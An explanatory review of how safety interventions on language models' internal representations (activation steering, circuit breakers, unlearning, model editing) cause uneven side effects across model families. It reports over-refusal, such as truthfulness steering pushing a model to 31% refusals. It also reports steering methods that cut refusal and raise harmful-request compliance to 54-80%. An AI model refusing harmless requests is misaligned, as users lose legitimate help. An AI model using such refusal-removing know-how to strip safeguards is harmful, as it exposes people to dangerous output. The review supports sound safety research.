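# Why safety interventions on a language model's internal representations work unevenly across model families

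## What do these interventions change, and what counts as harm?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually make such models safer by training them on examples of good answers or by filtering their inputs and outputs. Researchers can also change the vectors that a model computes between its input and its output, either directly or by altering the model's weights. The aim may be to make a model flatter users less, to stop it halfway through a harmful answer, to remove its knowledge of dangerous virology or to correct an outdated fact.

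Such a change often spreads beyond its target, and how far depends on the model. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered two Qwen models and one Llama model away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and from hallucination (making things up). Text coherence stayed above 89% in five of the six combinations of model and trait, but fell to 40% when they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct away from hallucination at the strongest setting. Each figure comes from a single run, though a gap that large is hard to explain by noise alone.

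### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each one. In models of the size just mentioned, this vector is a list of a few thousand numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 48 in Qwen2.5-14B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to without overwriting.

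*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer layer works. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several heads, and a feed-forward block. For the current token, each head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, gathers information from their residual streams in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's updated vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the product to the token's residual stream.

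After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a bad token becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

The effect of an intervention also depends heavily on normalization, which most modern transformers apply to the stream before each block. LayerNorm, the older procedure, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scaling. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, leaves out the subtraction. Both give the block a vector of roughly standard length, so the block responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length.

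Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the residual stream. If the stream's length (the activation norm) is 100, its direction turns by about 6 degrees. If the norm is 5, it turns by about 63 degrees, and the next block receives mostly the added vector.

Activation norms vary widely across layers and models. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that they grow exponentially with depth in every model tested, though the growth pattern differs even within one architecture family. They also grow with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the norms in two older models, GPT-J and Pythia, were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in Llama, depending on the layer. The same steering strength can therefore be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another, which is why *Contrastive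 Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the activation norm.

### The interventions

Activation steering changes a model's activations during a run but not its weights, so turning it off restores the original model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) use the usual method. They derive a direction by contrasting hidden states on prompts that express a behaviour with those on prompts that suppress it, then add that direction to the residual stream at one layer, at every token.

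Representation rerouting (RR) permanently changes a model's weights. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tune small add-on matrices, called adapters, until the hidden states behind harmful outputs point away from their original direction. During the same training, they use a second set of examples to hold ordinary hidden states in place. Afterwards the model runs without any extra step.

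Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) also changes the weights permanently. It fine-tunes the model to push its hidden states on an unwanted topic towards a random vector. The forget set contains examples of the unwanted topic, and the retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. For instance, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used biosecurity texts as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set.

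"Unlearning" can refer to two goals, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*: undoing the effect of particular training examples, and removing a whole concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. Removing dangerous knowledge is an example of the second goal, so the fine-tuning has to generalize beyond the examples in the forget set. But those examples don't show where the concept ends, and plenty of harmless virology is closely related to the dangerous kind.

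Model editing also permanently changes selected weights, so that a model gives a new answer about a particular fact. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) check whether the new answer appears, whether it still appears when they rephrase the question, and whether answers to unrelated questions stay correct. The last property is called locality, or specificity in some papers.

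An intervention applied while a model runs can also change its weights. In "preventative" steering, the main subject of the audit by Tang and colleagues, the researcher adds the vector while fine-tuning the model and removes it afterwards. This is meant to make it unnecessary for training to write the unwanted trait into the weights. The vector's effect on the weights remains after it is removed.

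### Kinds of collateral harm

Collateral harm is any unintended loss of fluency, knowledge, skill or safe behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the side effects of steering into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. When comparing models, it helps to split safety further into refusing too much and refusing too little, because the two errors could cancel out in a single average.

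**Lost fluency** is the most visible harm. The text repeats itself, becomes ungrammatical or stops making sense. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how the hidden state drifts away from anything the model normally computes as steering grows stronger or its additions build up over many tokens, making the text repetitive. Unlearning can also damage fluency. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct repeated single tokens after two unlearning methods that train on the model's outputs rather than its hidden states.

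Perplexity, a common measure of this kind of damage, is lower when a language model predicts a text better. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as hard as choosing evenly among four. In *RA²* (2026), RMU raised the perplexity of the correct answers to 500 general-knowledge questions from 1.58 to 2.94. This increase alone doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge or only became worse at putting it into words.

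**Lost knowledge or skill** therefore needs its own test. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after gradient ascent, a crude unlearning method that trains a model to do worse on the forget set. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for material closest to the unlearned topic, 3.6 points for material further away, and 2.9 points for the most distant material. Perplexity rose in the same order, so the two measures agreed in this test of one model and one method.

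**Over-refusal** means refusing harmless requests. It can appear even when an intervention isn't meant to affect refusal. In *IDEEA* (2026), steering Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, towards truthfulness with an established method increased the share of true answers, but refusals rose to 31% of all answers. A reply such as "I have no comment" is never false, and a chat model already has a strong tendency to produce it. Adding a refusal direction on purpose also makes models refuse prompts they would otherwise accept. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the size of this effect varied substantially by family, with Llama the most affected.

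**Weakened safety** is the opposite failure, in which the model complies with requests it used to refuse. When Tang and colleagues applied preventative steering against sycophancy to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compliance with unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the same model's compliance started and ended at 48%. Steering against hallucination sharply reduced HarmBench compliance on all three models. The direction of the side effect therefore depended on the trait, the model and the test. General knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so they would not have revealed these changes.

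These harms often occur together. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports, among other changes, that the model left more blanks in the text, contradicted itself more within an answer, made more false statements, and less often declined to answer or corrected a mistaken premise.

### How a test score survives when the text does not

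The standard check for lost ability is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes the usual scoring method. The evaluator compares the scores that the model assigns to the four options and takes the highest as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For example, a model might give the correct letter, B, a probability of 0.7 and each of the other letters 0.1. After a damaging intervention, it might give a meaningless token 0.99, B 0.004 and each of the other letters 0.002. The evaluator would still mark the question correct, because B scores higher than A, C and D. If the same model were generating text freely, it would almost certainly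 produce the meaningless token and then use it as input for the next step.

Singh and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, SimNPO and RMU, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After SimNPO, which works on outputs, the model's MMLU score fell only from 59.6% to 57.7%, but its score for variety of wording, which drops as text repeats itself, fell from 637 to 101. When a judge model compared its answers with the original model's, its win rate was 0.10, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. RMU lowered MMLU by ten points, to 49.6%, but variety stayed at 618 and the win rate was 0.37. SimNPO therefore ranks higher on MMLU, even though its text was far more repetitive and its answers compared worse with the original's.

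Two interventions can lead a model to the same wrong answer while changing its logits differently. Fan and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a virology question after applying RMU and, separately, NPO, a relative of SimNPO. Both versions chose the same wrong option, and a wrong answer was the goal on this topic. NPO had lowered the scores of all four options to a similar level, far below those of the malformed tokens the model produced in free writing. RMU had kept the scores closer to the original model's but changed their order. RMU's free answer was no better here ("it is not the way it is added by someone"), although across their tests it preserved open-ended performance better than NPO did.

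A falling score can also mislead. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, beat chance on MMLU when the researchers scored the text of the answers, but not when they scored the letters A to D. Picking the right letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer, and an intervention could damage that skill without erasing any facts.

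### Base models, instruction-tuned models and families

Pre-training a language model on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests, holds a conversation and declines some of what users ask. Tuned versions usually have "Instruct" or "it" in their names. The choice between base and tuned models affects results enough that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* excludes instruction-tuned models, because tuning changes how a model follows a prompt.

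A model family is one developer's line of related models, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma or Mistral, which share much of their design and training recipe. Families differ in architecture. GPT-J and Pythia run attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, while Llama runs them in sequence. Gemma places its normalization differently from Llama and Qwen, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) attributes Gemma's more variable activation norms to this placement. Families also differ in tokenizer, training data and post-training, and researchers often compare models of different sizes. The large norms of GPT-J and Pythia might therefore come from the parallel layout, but they might equally come from any other difference between those models and Llama.

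Post-training alone can produce large differences in how often a model complies with harmful requests. Tang and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before any steering, the model complied with 8% of harmful requests after training on sycophantic examples and with 61% after training on hallucinated ones. Both Qwen models showed the same pattern. Zou and colleagues found a gap of similar size between two model families before they applied rerouting: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 complied with 57.8% of plainly worded harmful requests and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 12.4%. Post-training could therefore explain a difference in refusal between Llama and Mistral, though architecture may also contribute.

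Comparisons within a family are easier to interpret. A base model and its instruction-tuned version share an architecture and a pre-training run, so a difference between them points to post-training. Two sizes from one release share most of a recipe, but the larger has more layers, so a researcher has to decide which one corresponds to, say, layer 16 of the smaller. Tang and colleagues chose layers for Qwen2.5-14B by scaling up from the 7B model, and they warn that the 14B results may partly reflect a poor choice of layer.

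## Do steering results carry over from one model family to another?

Researchers usually test a new steering method on a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three well-known methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. All three methods had looked promising in their original papers, but many of the additional models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

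### Three methods away from their original models

DoLa is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix to get the probabilities the model would assign to each token if it stopped at that layer. DoLa then favours the tokens whose probability rises most between an early layer and the final one.

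Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is". At an early layer it gives Sydney a probability of 0.30 and Canberra 0.05, and at the last layer 0.40 and 0.30. Ordinarily the model would pick Sydney. DoLa divides the final probability by the early one, which gives about 1.3 for Sydney and 6 for Canberra, so it picks Canberra. A threshold rules out very unlikely tokens, because otherwise a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get the highest score. DoLa is steering only in a loose sense, since it changes the output scores and not the residual stream.

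The original paper tested DoLa only on Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One TruthfulQA score is the share of probability a model assigns to the true answers. At the best settings they found, DoLa raised this score from 0.41 to 0.52 for Llama 1 7B, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.51 for Qwen 2 7B and from 0.63 to 0.46 for Qwen 2 72B. On a second test, where a model picks the factual ending of a news passage, Llama 1's accuracy rose from 58% to 63% and Qwen 2 7B's fell from 69% to 68%.

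DoLa's effect also varies within the Llama family, so family alone doesn't explain why it helped Llama 1 and not Qwen 2. Llama 2 7B, which has nearly the same architecture as Llama 1 7B, went only from 0.43 to 0.44 on the same TruthfulQA score, and Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.49. A weak starting point doesn't fully explain the gains either. Llama 1 started well below Qwen 2, and Pythia, another weak model, also gained on TruthfulQA, but OLMo 7B started at 0.40, almost level with Llama 1, and gained nothing.

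Part of DoLa's original success also came from a scoring error. The original evaluation added up each answer's raw token scores without first converting them to probabilities, which favoured longer answers. With that scoring, Llama 1 appeared to reach 0.64. Correcting the error cut the gain from 23 points to 11.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, build on in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few examples such as "hot, cold; tall, short", a language model will usually continue the pattern with a new word. Both methods compress the examples into one vector, which should let the model do the task without any examples in the prompt.

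The researcher makes a task vector by running a prompt with five examples and copying the residual stream at one layer. The researcher then runs a new prompt without examples and overwrites its residual stream at that layer with the copy.

To build a function vector, the researcher runs the model on many prompts that each give ten examples of a task, and averages each attention head's output across them. To find which heads matter, the researcher scrambles the examples so that they no longer show the task, inserts the heads' average outputs one at a time, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. The function vector v is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-ranked heads. The researcher adds it to the residual stream h at one layer, so that h becomes h + λv, where λ sets the strength.

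Da Silva and colleagues used 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translations. They compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when shown five examples ("five-shot" accuracy). The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which steering recovered at least a given share of five-shot accuracy.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
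|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Tuning covered 2 to 1,024 heads, strengths from 0.5 to 64, and every layer. The figures are optimistic because they use the best score from any combination. Even so, only two fifths of the pairs that missed the 90% mark with default settings reached it after tuning. Those pairs had failed to transfer because the default settings, including strength, were a poor choice for them (the next section discusses strength). The remaining pairs, 48% of the total, missed the mark at every setting tried.

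The models also differed in how many heads they needed. GPT-J came close to its best score on the capital-city task with 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral 7B v0.3 showed no effect on the same task until the vector included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of its heads. Function vectors were first proposed on the assumption that a handful of heads carry the task. That holds here for GPT-J, the model studied most closely in the original work, but not for Mistral.

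All these numbers measure whether the intended effect transfers, not whether the output stays fluent. A function vector counts as successful if the model's next token is right, even if the model then repeats that token forever.

### Looking for an architectural cause

Da Silva and colleagues looked for features of the models that might explain the failures. They compared the number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size, residual stream width, attention type, activation function (the nonlinear step in the feed-forward block) and context length, but found no discernible pattern.

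This makes a simple architectural explanation less likely, but it is weak evidence against architectural explanations in general. The models also differ in training data and optimization, which could hide a moderate effect of architecture. And models from one family resemble each other, so 36 models from 14 families provide much less evidence than 36 independent cases would.

Gemma 2 9B was the one outlier. In most models, the logit lens shows no confident prediction until the late layers, but in Gemma 2 9B the top token already has a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. Da Silva and colleagues point out that Google trained this model by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. If distillation is the cause, the difference comes from training rather than architecture. But Gemma 2 also places its normalization differently,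 and we can't determine from one model which of its unusual features is responsible.

When the researchers followed the answers to TruthfulQA questions through the layers, the correct and incorrect answers both stayed improbable for many layers and then became more probable at the same layer. DoLa can do little in that case, because the early layers don't distinguish truth from falsehood. The researchers suspected that the late rise comes from a second stage of pre-training, which developers now often add, with better data and a much lower learning rate. They could test this idea about training more directly.

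OLMo's developers publish copies of the model saved during training, so researchers could check whether the second training stage causes the late rise. They found no significant difference between the end of the first stage and the end of the second. The rise was already there after 100 billion tokens, very early in pre-training, so the second stage isn't its cause in OLMo. This comparison is cleaner than any across families because it holds architecture fixed, but it covers only one model and the pattern DoLa depends on. It doesn't measure how well steering worked at each point.

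### Different side effects in three families

A steering method can have its intended effect in two models and still do different damage in each. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) measured this in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The study used five steering methods (ACE, CAA, DIM, LAT and PCA), which differ in how they derive a direction from contrasting examples and where they apply it. It steered each model to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then tested a wide range of the model's other behaviours.

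They measure side effects with entanglement, the square root of the average squared change in score across all datasets outside the target. One large side effect counts for more than several small ones with the same total. For example, changes of 0, 0, 0 and 20 points give an entanglement of 10, while four changes of 5 points give 5.

The largest side effects were on social behaviour, including sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging users to become attached, and on judgement about moral and political questions. Entanglement in these two areas exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on Gemma and Qwen. It stayed below 2% on reasoning tests in all three.

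Entanglement includes both improvements and losses. Excluding political views, Siu and colleagues found 515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial ones and 132 cases of no change. The harmful changes were generally larger and made up 84% of the sum of squared changes.

What went wrong depended on both the target and the model:

- **Less refusal** made sycophancy and the encouragement of attachment worse fairly consistently. It also severely damaged Llama's scores for explicit bias and everyday morality, while the effect on Qwen was negligible. Siu and colleagues left out steering towards more refusal because it is known to end in blanket refusal.
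- **Less hallucination** moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Llama suffered even when the researchers applied the steering only to prompts that seemed to need it. It complied with more harmful requests, became far more explicitly biased and did worse on morality.
- **Less bias** changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated, although the bias itself improved by less than 20% even in the successful cases.

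The political results also show that a difference in answer format can be mistaken for a difference in opinion. Across the main experiments, Llama failed to give a valid answer to 67% of the political questions and Gemma to 35%, against 0.1% for Qwen. Siu and colleagues don't give the failure rate without steering, so these failures may have little to do with steering. The researchers switched to comparing the probabilities of the two permitted answers, and the shifts to the left and right come from that method.

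To compare methods, they divided the improvement in the target behaviour by the entanglement. A higher ratio means more of the wanted effect for each unit of side effect, and a negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse. The table shows the best method for each model and that method's ratio.

| Steering target | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | ACE, 5.96 | ACE, 7.91 | ACE, 9.68 |
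| Less hallucination | CAA, 0.04 | PCA, 1.76 | ACE, 1.20 |
| Less bias | LAT, 7.05 | DIM, 5.61 | LAT, 8.37 |

The choice of method carries over between model families for refusal but not for bias. On bias, LAT was the best of the five methods on Gemma and Qwen but the worst on Llama, where its ratio was 1.42. Testing only Gemma and Qwen would have given good reason to recommend the worst method for Llama.

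The five methods for reducing hallucination had little effect on Gemma, and four of them had negative ratios. Gemma's small size alone can't explain this. It is by far the smallest of the three models, but Siu and colleagues also tested the even smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and all five methods had positive ratios on it, from 0.90 to 2.15.

But size matters within a family. DIM's ratio for bias was −2.75 on the 1.5B Qwen model, 0.54 on the 3B and 6.88 on the 7B. Across the three main models, each from a different developer, it ranged only from 5.22 to 6.88. The ranking of methods held up better than the ratios. Siu and colleagues conclude that it is stable across Qwen sizes, and LAT came first for bias at all three. Ratios like these swing widely when the side effects are small, so I would not read much into any single one.

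The models also differed before the main tests, when the researchers discarded any setting that shifted a model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. At least one DIM setting for refusal passed this filter on Llama and Qwen, but none did on Gemma. Once the researchers removed the filter, DIM had a strong effect on Gemma too, but only with settings that shifted those probabilities by more than the limit.

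Siu and colleagues suggest that these patterns may come from superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If the overlaps differ between models, the side effects will too. They did not test this hypothesis.

### The same behaviours tend to resist

The model seems to matter a great deal in the results so far, but an earlier study puts more weight on the behaviour being steered. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two older chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, on 40 behaviours ranging from power-seeking to an interest in science. The models differ in size, architecture and training data.

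Each test question had two answers, A and B, one of which showed the behaviour. The researchers derived a steering vector by contrasting the two answers and added it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they recorded the gap between the logits of the two letters. If steering works, the gap grows steadily with strength. They measured "steerability" as the slope of the line relating the gap to the strength.

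Tan and colleagues found behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other. The rank correlation was 0.769, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. It fell to 0.586 when they changed the prompt's instructions, for example by telling the model that it did or didn't have the trait. They later added Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b and again found high correlations between every pair. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset used to define the behaviour.

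The correlation is reasonable evidence about which behaviours resist steering, but it doesn't show that the two models respond equally. If every behaviour were half as steerable in Qwen as in Llama, the correlation would still be 1. The study also chose the best layer for each model (layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen), so it doesn't show that the same settings would have worked for both.

Steering's effect on individual prompts was less predictable than its average effect. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts. Some of this came from irrelevant details, such as whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels. The amount of variation between prompts was only moderately correlated across the two models (0.465).

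Da Silva and colleagues' results partly agree. Function vectors for translating out of English worked poorly in many of their models, so some of the difficulty there also comes from the task. But these results all concern the intended effect. Tan and colleagues looked only at the choice between two letters. A behaviour can be equally steerable in two models even when the side effects differ as much as they did between Llama and Qwen in *SteeringSafety*.

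### Base models against their tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version isolates the effect of post-training better than any comparison between families. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) makes this comparison for three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6B, 8B and 14B) and for SmolLM3-3B.

They gave the models two tasks. The first was to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf or the colour red, into responses to general requests like "Tell a story" or "Describe a place". The second was to write less toxic text in response to prompts designed to provoke toxicity. They compared three steering methods (CAA, ITI and Linear AcT) with a plain instruction in the prompt and with light fine-tuning. A larger language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept or the absence of toxicity.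 For the concept task, it also rated fluency and how well the text followed the original request.

In the base models, steering could introduce the concept, but the text then became much less fluent and drifted from the request. One steered version of SmolLM3 kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". In the tuned models, steering almost completely failed to introduce the concept. The concept scores were barely above those of the unsteered models, and the texts were fluent, followed the prompt, and were mostly indistinguishable from ordinary output. Steering against toxicity still worked to some extent in the tuned models, though less than in the base models.

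This is good evidence that post-training affects how a model responds to steering. The pattern was similar in two families and across a wide range of sizes, and neither architecture nor pre-training can explain it. But the test wasn't perfectly controlled, because the tuned models received their prompts in a chat format, with a system message, both when the researchers derived the steering vectors and when they applied them. Some of the difference could come from the format rather than the changed weights. Steering also became less effective as the Qwen3 models got larger.

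Da Silva and colleagues had also compared base and post-trained models, with mixed results. Function vectors worked better on average in the post-trained models, especially where the base model had done badly, but task vectors worked worse. The task vector result agrees with the other study's finding that post-training weakens steering, while the function vector result is the reverse.

The way Da Silva and colleagues scored steering can't explain the reversal on its own. They divided each model's steered accuracy by its own five-shot accuracy, so if post-training made a model worse at learning from examples, this ratio would rise even if steering didn't improve. But they scored task vectors the same way, and those scores fell.

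How the vector enters the model is another possible explanation. A task vector overwrites the residual stream, while a function vector adds to it. Post-training might make overwriting more harmful, because the erased part could hold more of what the model needs. That might explain why the two methods gave different results in Da Silva and colleagues' study. It doesn't explain the results of Macocco and colleagues, because CAA and ITI also add a vector and still failed on the tuned models.

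I find a third explanation more convincing, although neither study tested it. Post-training teaches a model to work out what the user wants and do it, which would help a vector that supplies the request and hinder one that competes with it. In the function-vector experiments, the prompt contains a word with no examples of what to do with it, and the vector supplies the missing task. In the concept experiments, the prompt already contains a task, "Describe a place", and the vector pushes the model towards carrots instead. Macocco and colleagues describe the tuned models as following the instruction and ignoring the push towards the concept, which fits this explanation.

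The search for good settings may also affect the results. Da Silva and colleagues tried strengths up to 64 and took the best result, and their post-trained models came out ahead mainly when the vector included many heads. Macocco and colleagues recommend searching over settings for two of their three steering methods, because the best choice depends on the goal. A tuned model might need stronger steering before the concept appears, though its text may not stay fluent at that strength.

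Some steering still works on tuned models. Every model in the main *SteeringSafety* experiments was instruction-tuned, and two of the five methods, ACE and DIM, had a large effect on refusal. With these two, compliance on harmful validation prompts reached between 54% and 80%, depending on the model. With the other three, it never exceeded 7%. Post-training strengthens refusal, so a tuned model may represent it more distinctly than concepts such as an interest in carrots. This is again a conjecture, but it would explain why toxicity, which post-training also targets, still responded to steering when those concepts did not.

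The tuned Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models stayed fluent under steering largely because the steering hardly affected them. If we compared only side effects, they would look more robust than the base models. A model family that seems to tolerate an intervention well could also have barely responded to it. Before calling that family robust, a researcher has to check that the intervention had the same intended effect there as in the family that broke down.

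## How much of the difference comes from the way strength is measured?

A model can seem to tolerate steering only because the added vector was too short to matter. Most steering papers report strength as a coefficient α in the formula

h' = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at one layer and v is the steering vector. The same α can mean very different things in two models, because either v or h may be much longer in one of them. Relative strength takes both lengths into account:

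relative strength = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 20. That is 40% of an activation of norm 50, but under 5% of one of norm 430. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the first by about 22 degrees and the second by under 3. (The coefficient in RMU, which sets the length of its random target vector, raises the same problem.)

### Coefficients that differ tenfold or more

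Gaps of this size occur between popular models. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) changed the tense of sentences written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and their aspect (the difference between "she drives" and "she is driving"). Their vectors had length 1, so α was the length of what they added. Llama needed an α of 5 to 25, and Qwen needed 100 to 250.

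Qwen's activation norms were generally higher, which may explain the gap. In both models, the norm and the best α grew with depth. Klerings and colleagues also measured how strongly the original tense and aspect showed up in the hidden state. This signal stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation norm, so its absolute size grew from layer to layer, and overriding it took stronger steering in later layers.

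In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) found an even larger gap between the same two models when steering their answers to moral questions. At layer 10 of Qwen, the activation norm was about 430, so an α of 60 gave a relative strength of 0.14. In Llama, an α of 2 gave the same relative strength, which implies a norm of about 14. The two settings had similar effects. An α of 60 in Llama would have added a vector about four times as long as the activation.

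Shi attributes Qwen's large norm to 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights at low precision to save memory, and says the norm is typically about 50 without it. This explanation is doubtful because Llama also ran in 4-bit form and had a small norm, and Shi didn't repeat the experiment at full precision. A property of Qwen itself seems more likely to be the cause.

Steering strengths are also hard to compare when the directions come from sparse autoencoders, because the directions can differ in length. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions correspond to a recognizable concept, so researchers can steer with them. Every direction in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, has length 1, but Llama Scope does not fix the length.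 The Llama directions used in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) ranged in length from 0.87 to 2.14. Steering with a multiplier of 10 would therefore add a vector of length 10 to Gemma's hidden states, but one of length 8.7 to 21.4 to Llama's, depending on the direction.

Presa and de Oliveira needed coefficients of 8 to 14 to bring out emotions in a text with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 200 to 1,200 with Gemma-2-9B-IT. They put the gap at 75 to 100 times and attribute it mainly to the difference in convention. But the convention could account for a factor of about two at most, and their formula removes even that by dividing each direction by its own length before applying the coefficient. A larger activation norm in Gemma is a more plausible cause, though confirming this would require strengths measured relative to that norm.

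Their results allow one comparison that doesn't depend on units. In each model they steered with the direction most closely tied to its "AI assistant" persona. In Llama the useful coefficient was 4 and the text collapsed at 12. In Gemma the useful coefficient was 300 and the text collapsed at about 600. Collapse came at three times the useful strength in Llama and about twice in Gemma, a much smaller difference than the one between the raw coefficients. This comparison covers only one direction per model.

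### Does steering get easier as models grow?

Poorly matched strengths could also produce a false trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen examined this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, using 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma). They computed a direction for a concept such as Paris by averaging the hidden states on sentences about it and subtracting the average on neutral sentences.

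An initial experiment steered five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, using the raw vector with a fixed coefficient at a fixed layer, and measured success by the probability of a single target token. The effect grew steadily with model size. This does not by itself show that steerability emerges in larger models, because the relative strength of the intervention also varied. The raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size.

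Wu and colleagues then changed three things:

- **Units:** they set the strength as a fraction of the activation norm.
- **Readout:** they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words related to the target, such as "Eiffel", compared with words related to a control, such as Tokyo.
- **Operating point:** they picked the layer and strength that worked best on three quarters of the concepts, and scored the remaining quarter. They repeated this until they had scored every concept.

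A concept passed if its own direction favoured the target words, the control's direction favoured the control words, and random directions did neither. The table shows the share of concepts that passed in each Qwen3 model.

| Operating point | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (two thirds of the way through the layers, relative strength 1) | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
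| Chosen on held-out concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

With the fixed operating point, steering seems to fail in most of the larger models. With the held-out one, it works for most concepts at every size. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the first uses 8 concepts and the second 24. The choice of layer caused most of the problem. Steering worked best about 80% of the way through every model, so the fixed point, at two thirds, was too early for all of them. The best strength varied more between models than the best layer did.

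With all three changes, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The interval includes zero, so there is no reliable trend, but a moderate rise remains possible. Even a slope of 0.73 would add only about 3.3 between the smallest and largest of the five models. The difference between two neighbouring sizes, 1.7B (17.2) and 4B (6.9), was about three times that.

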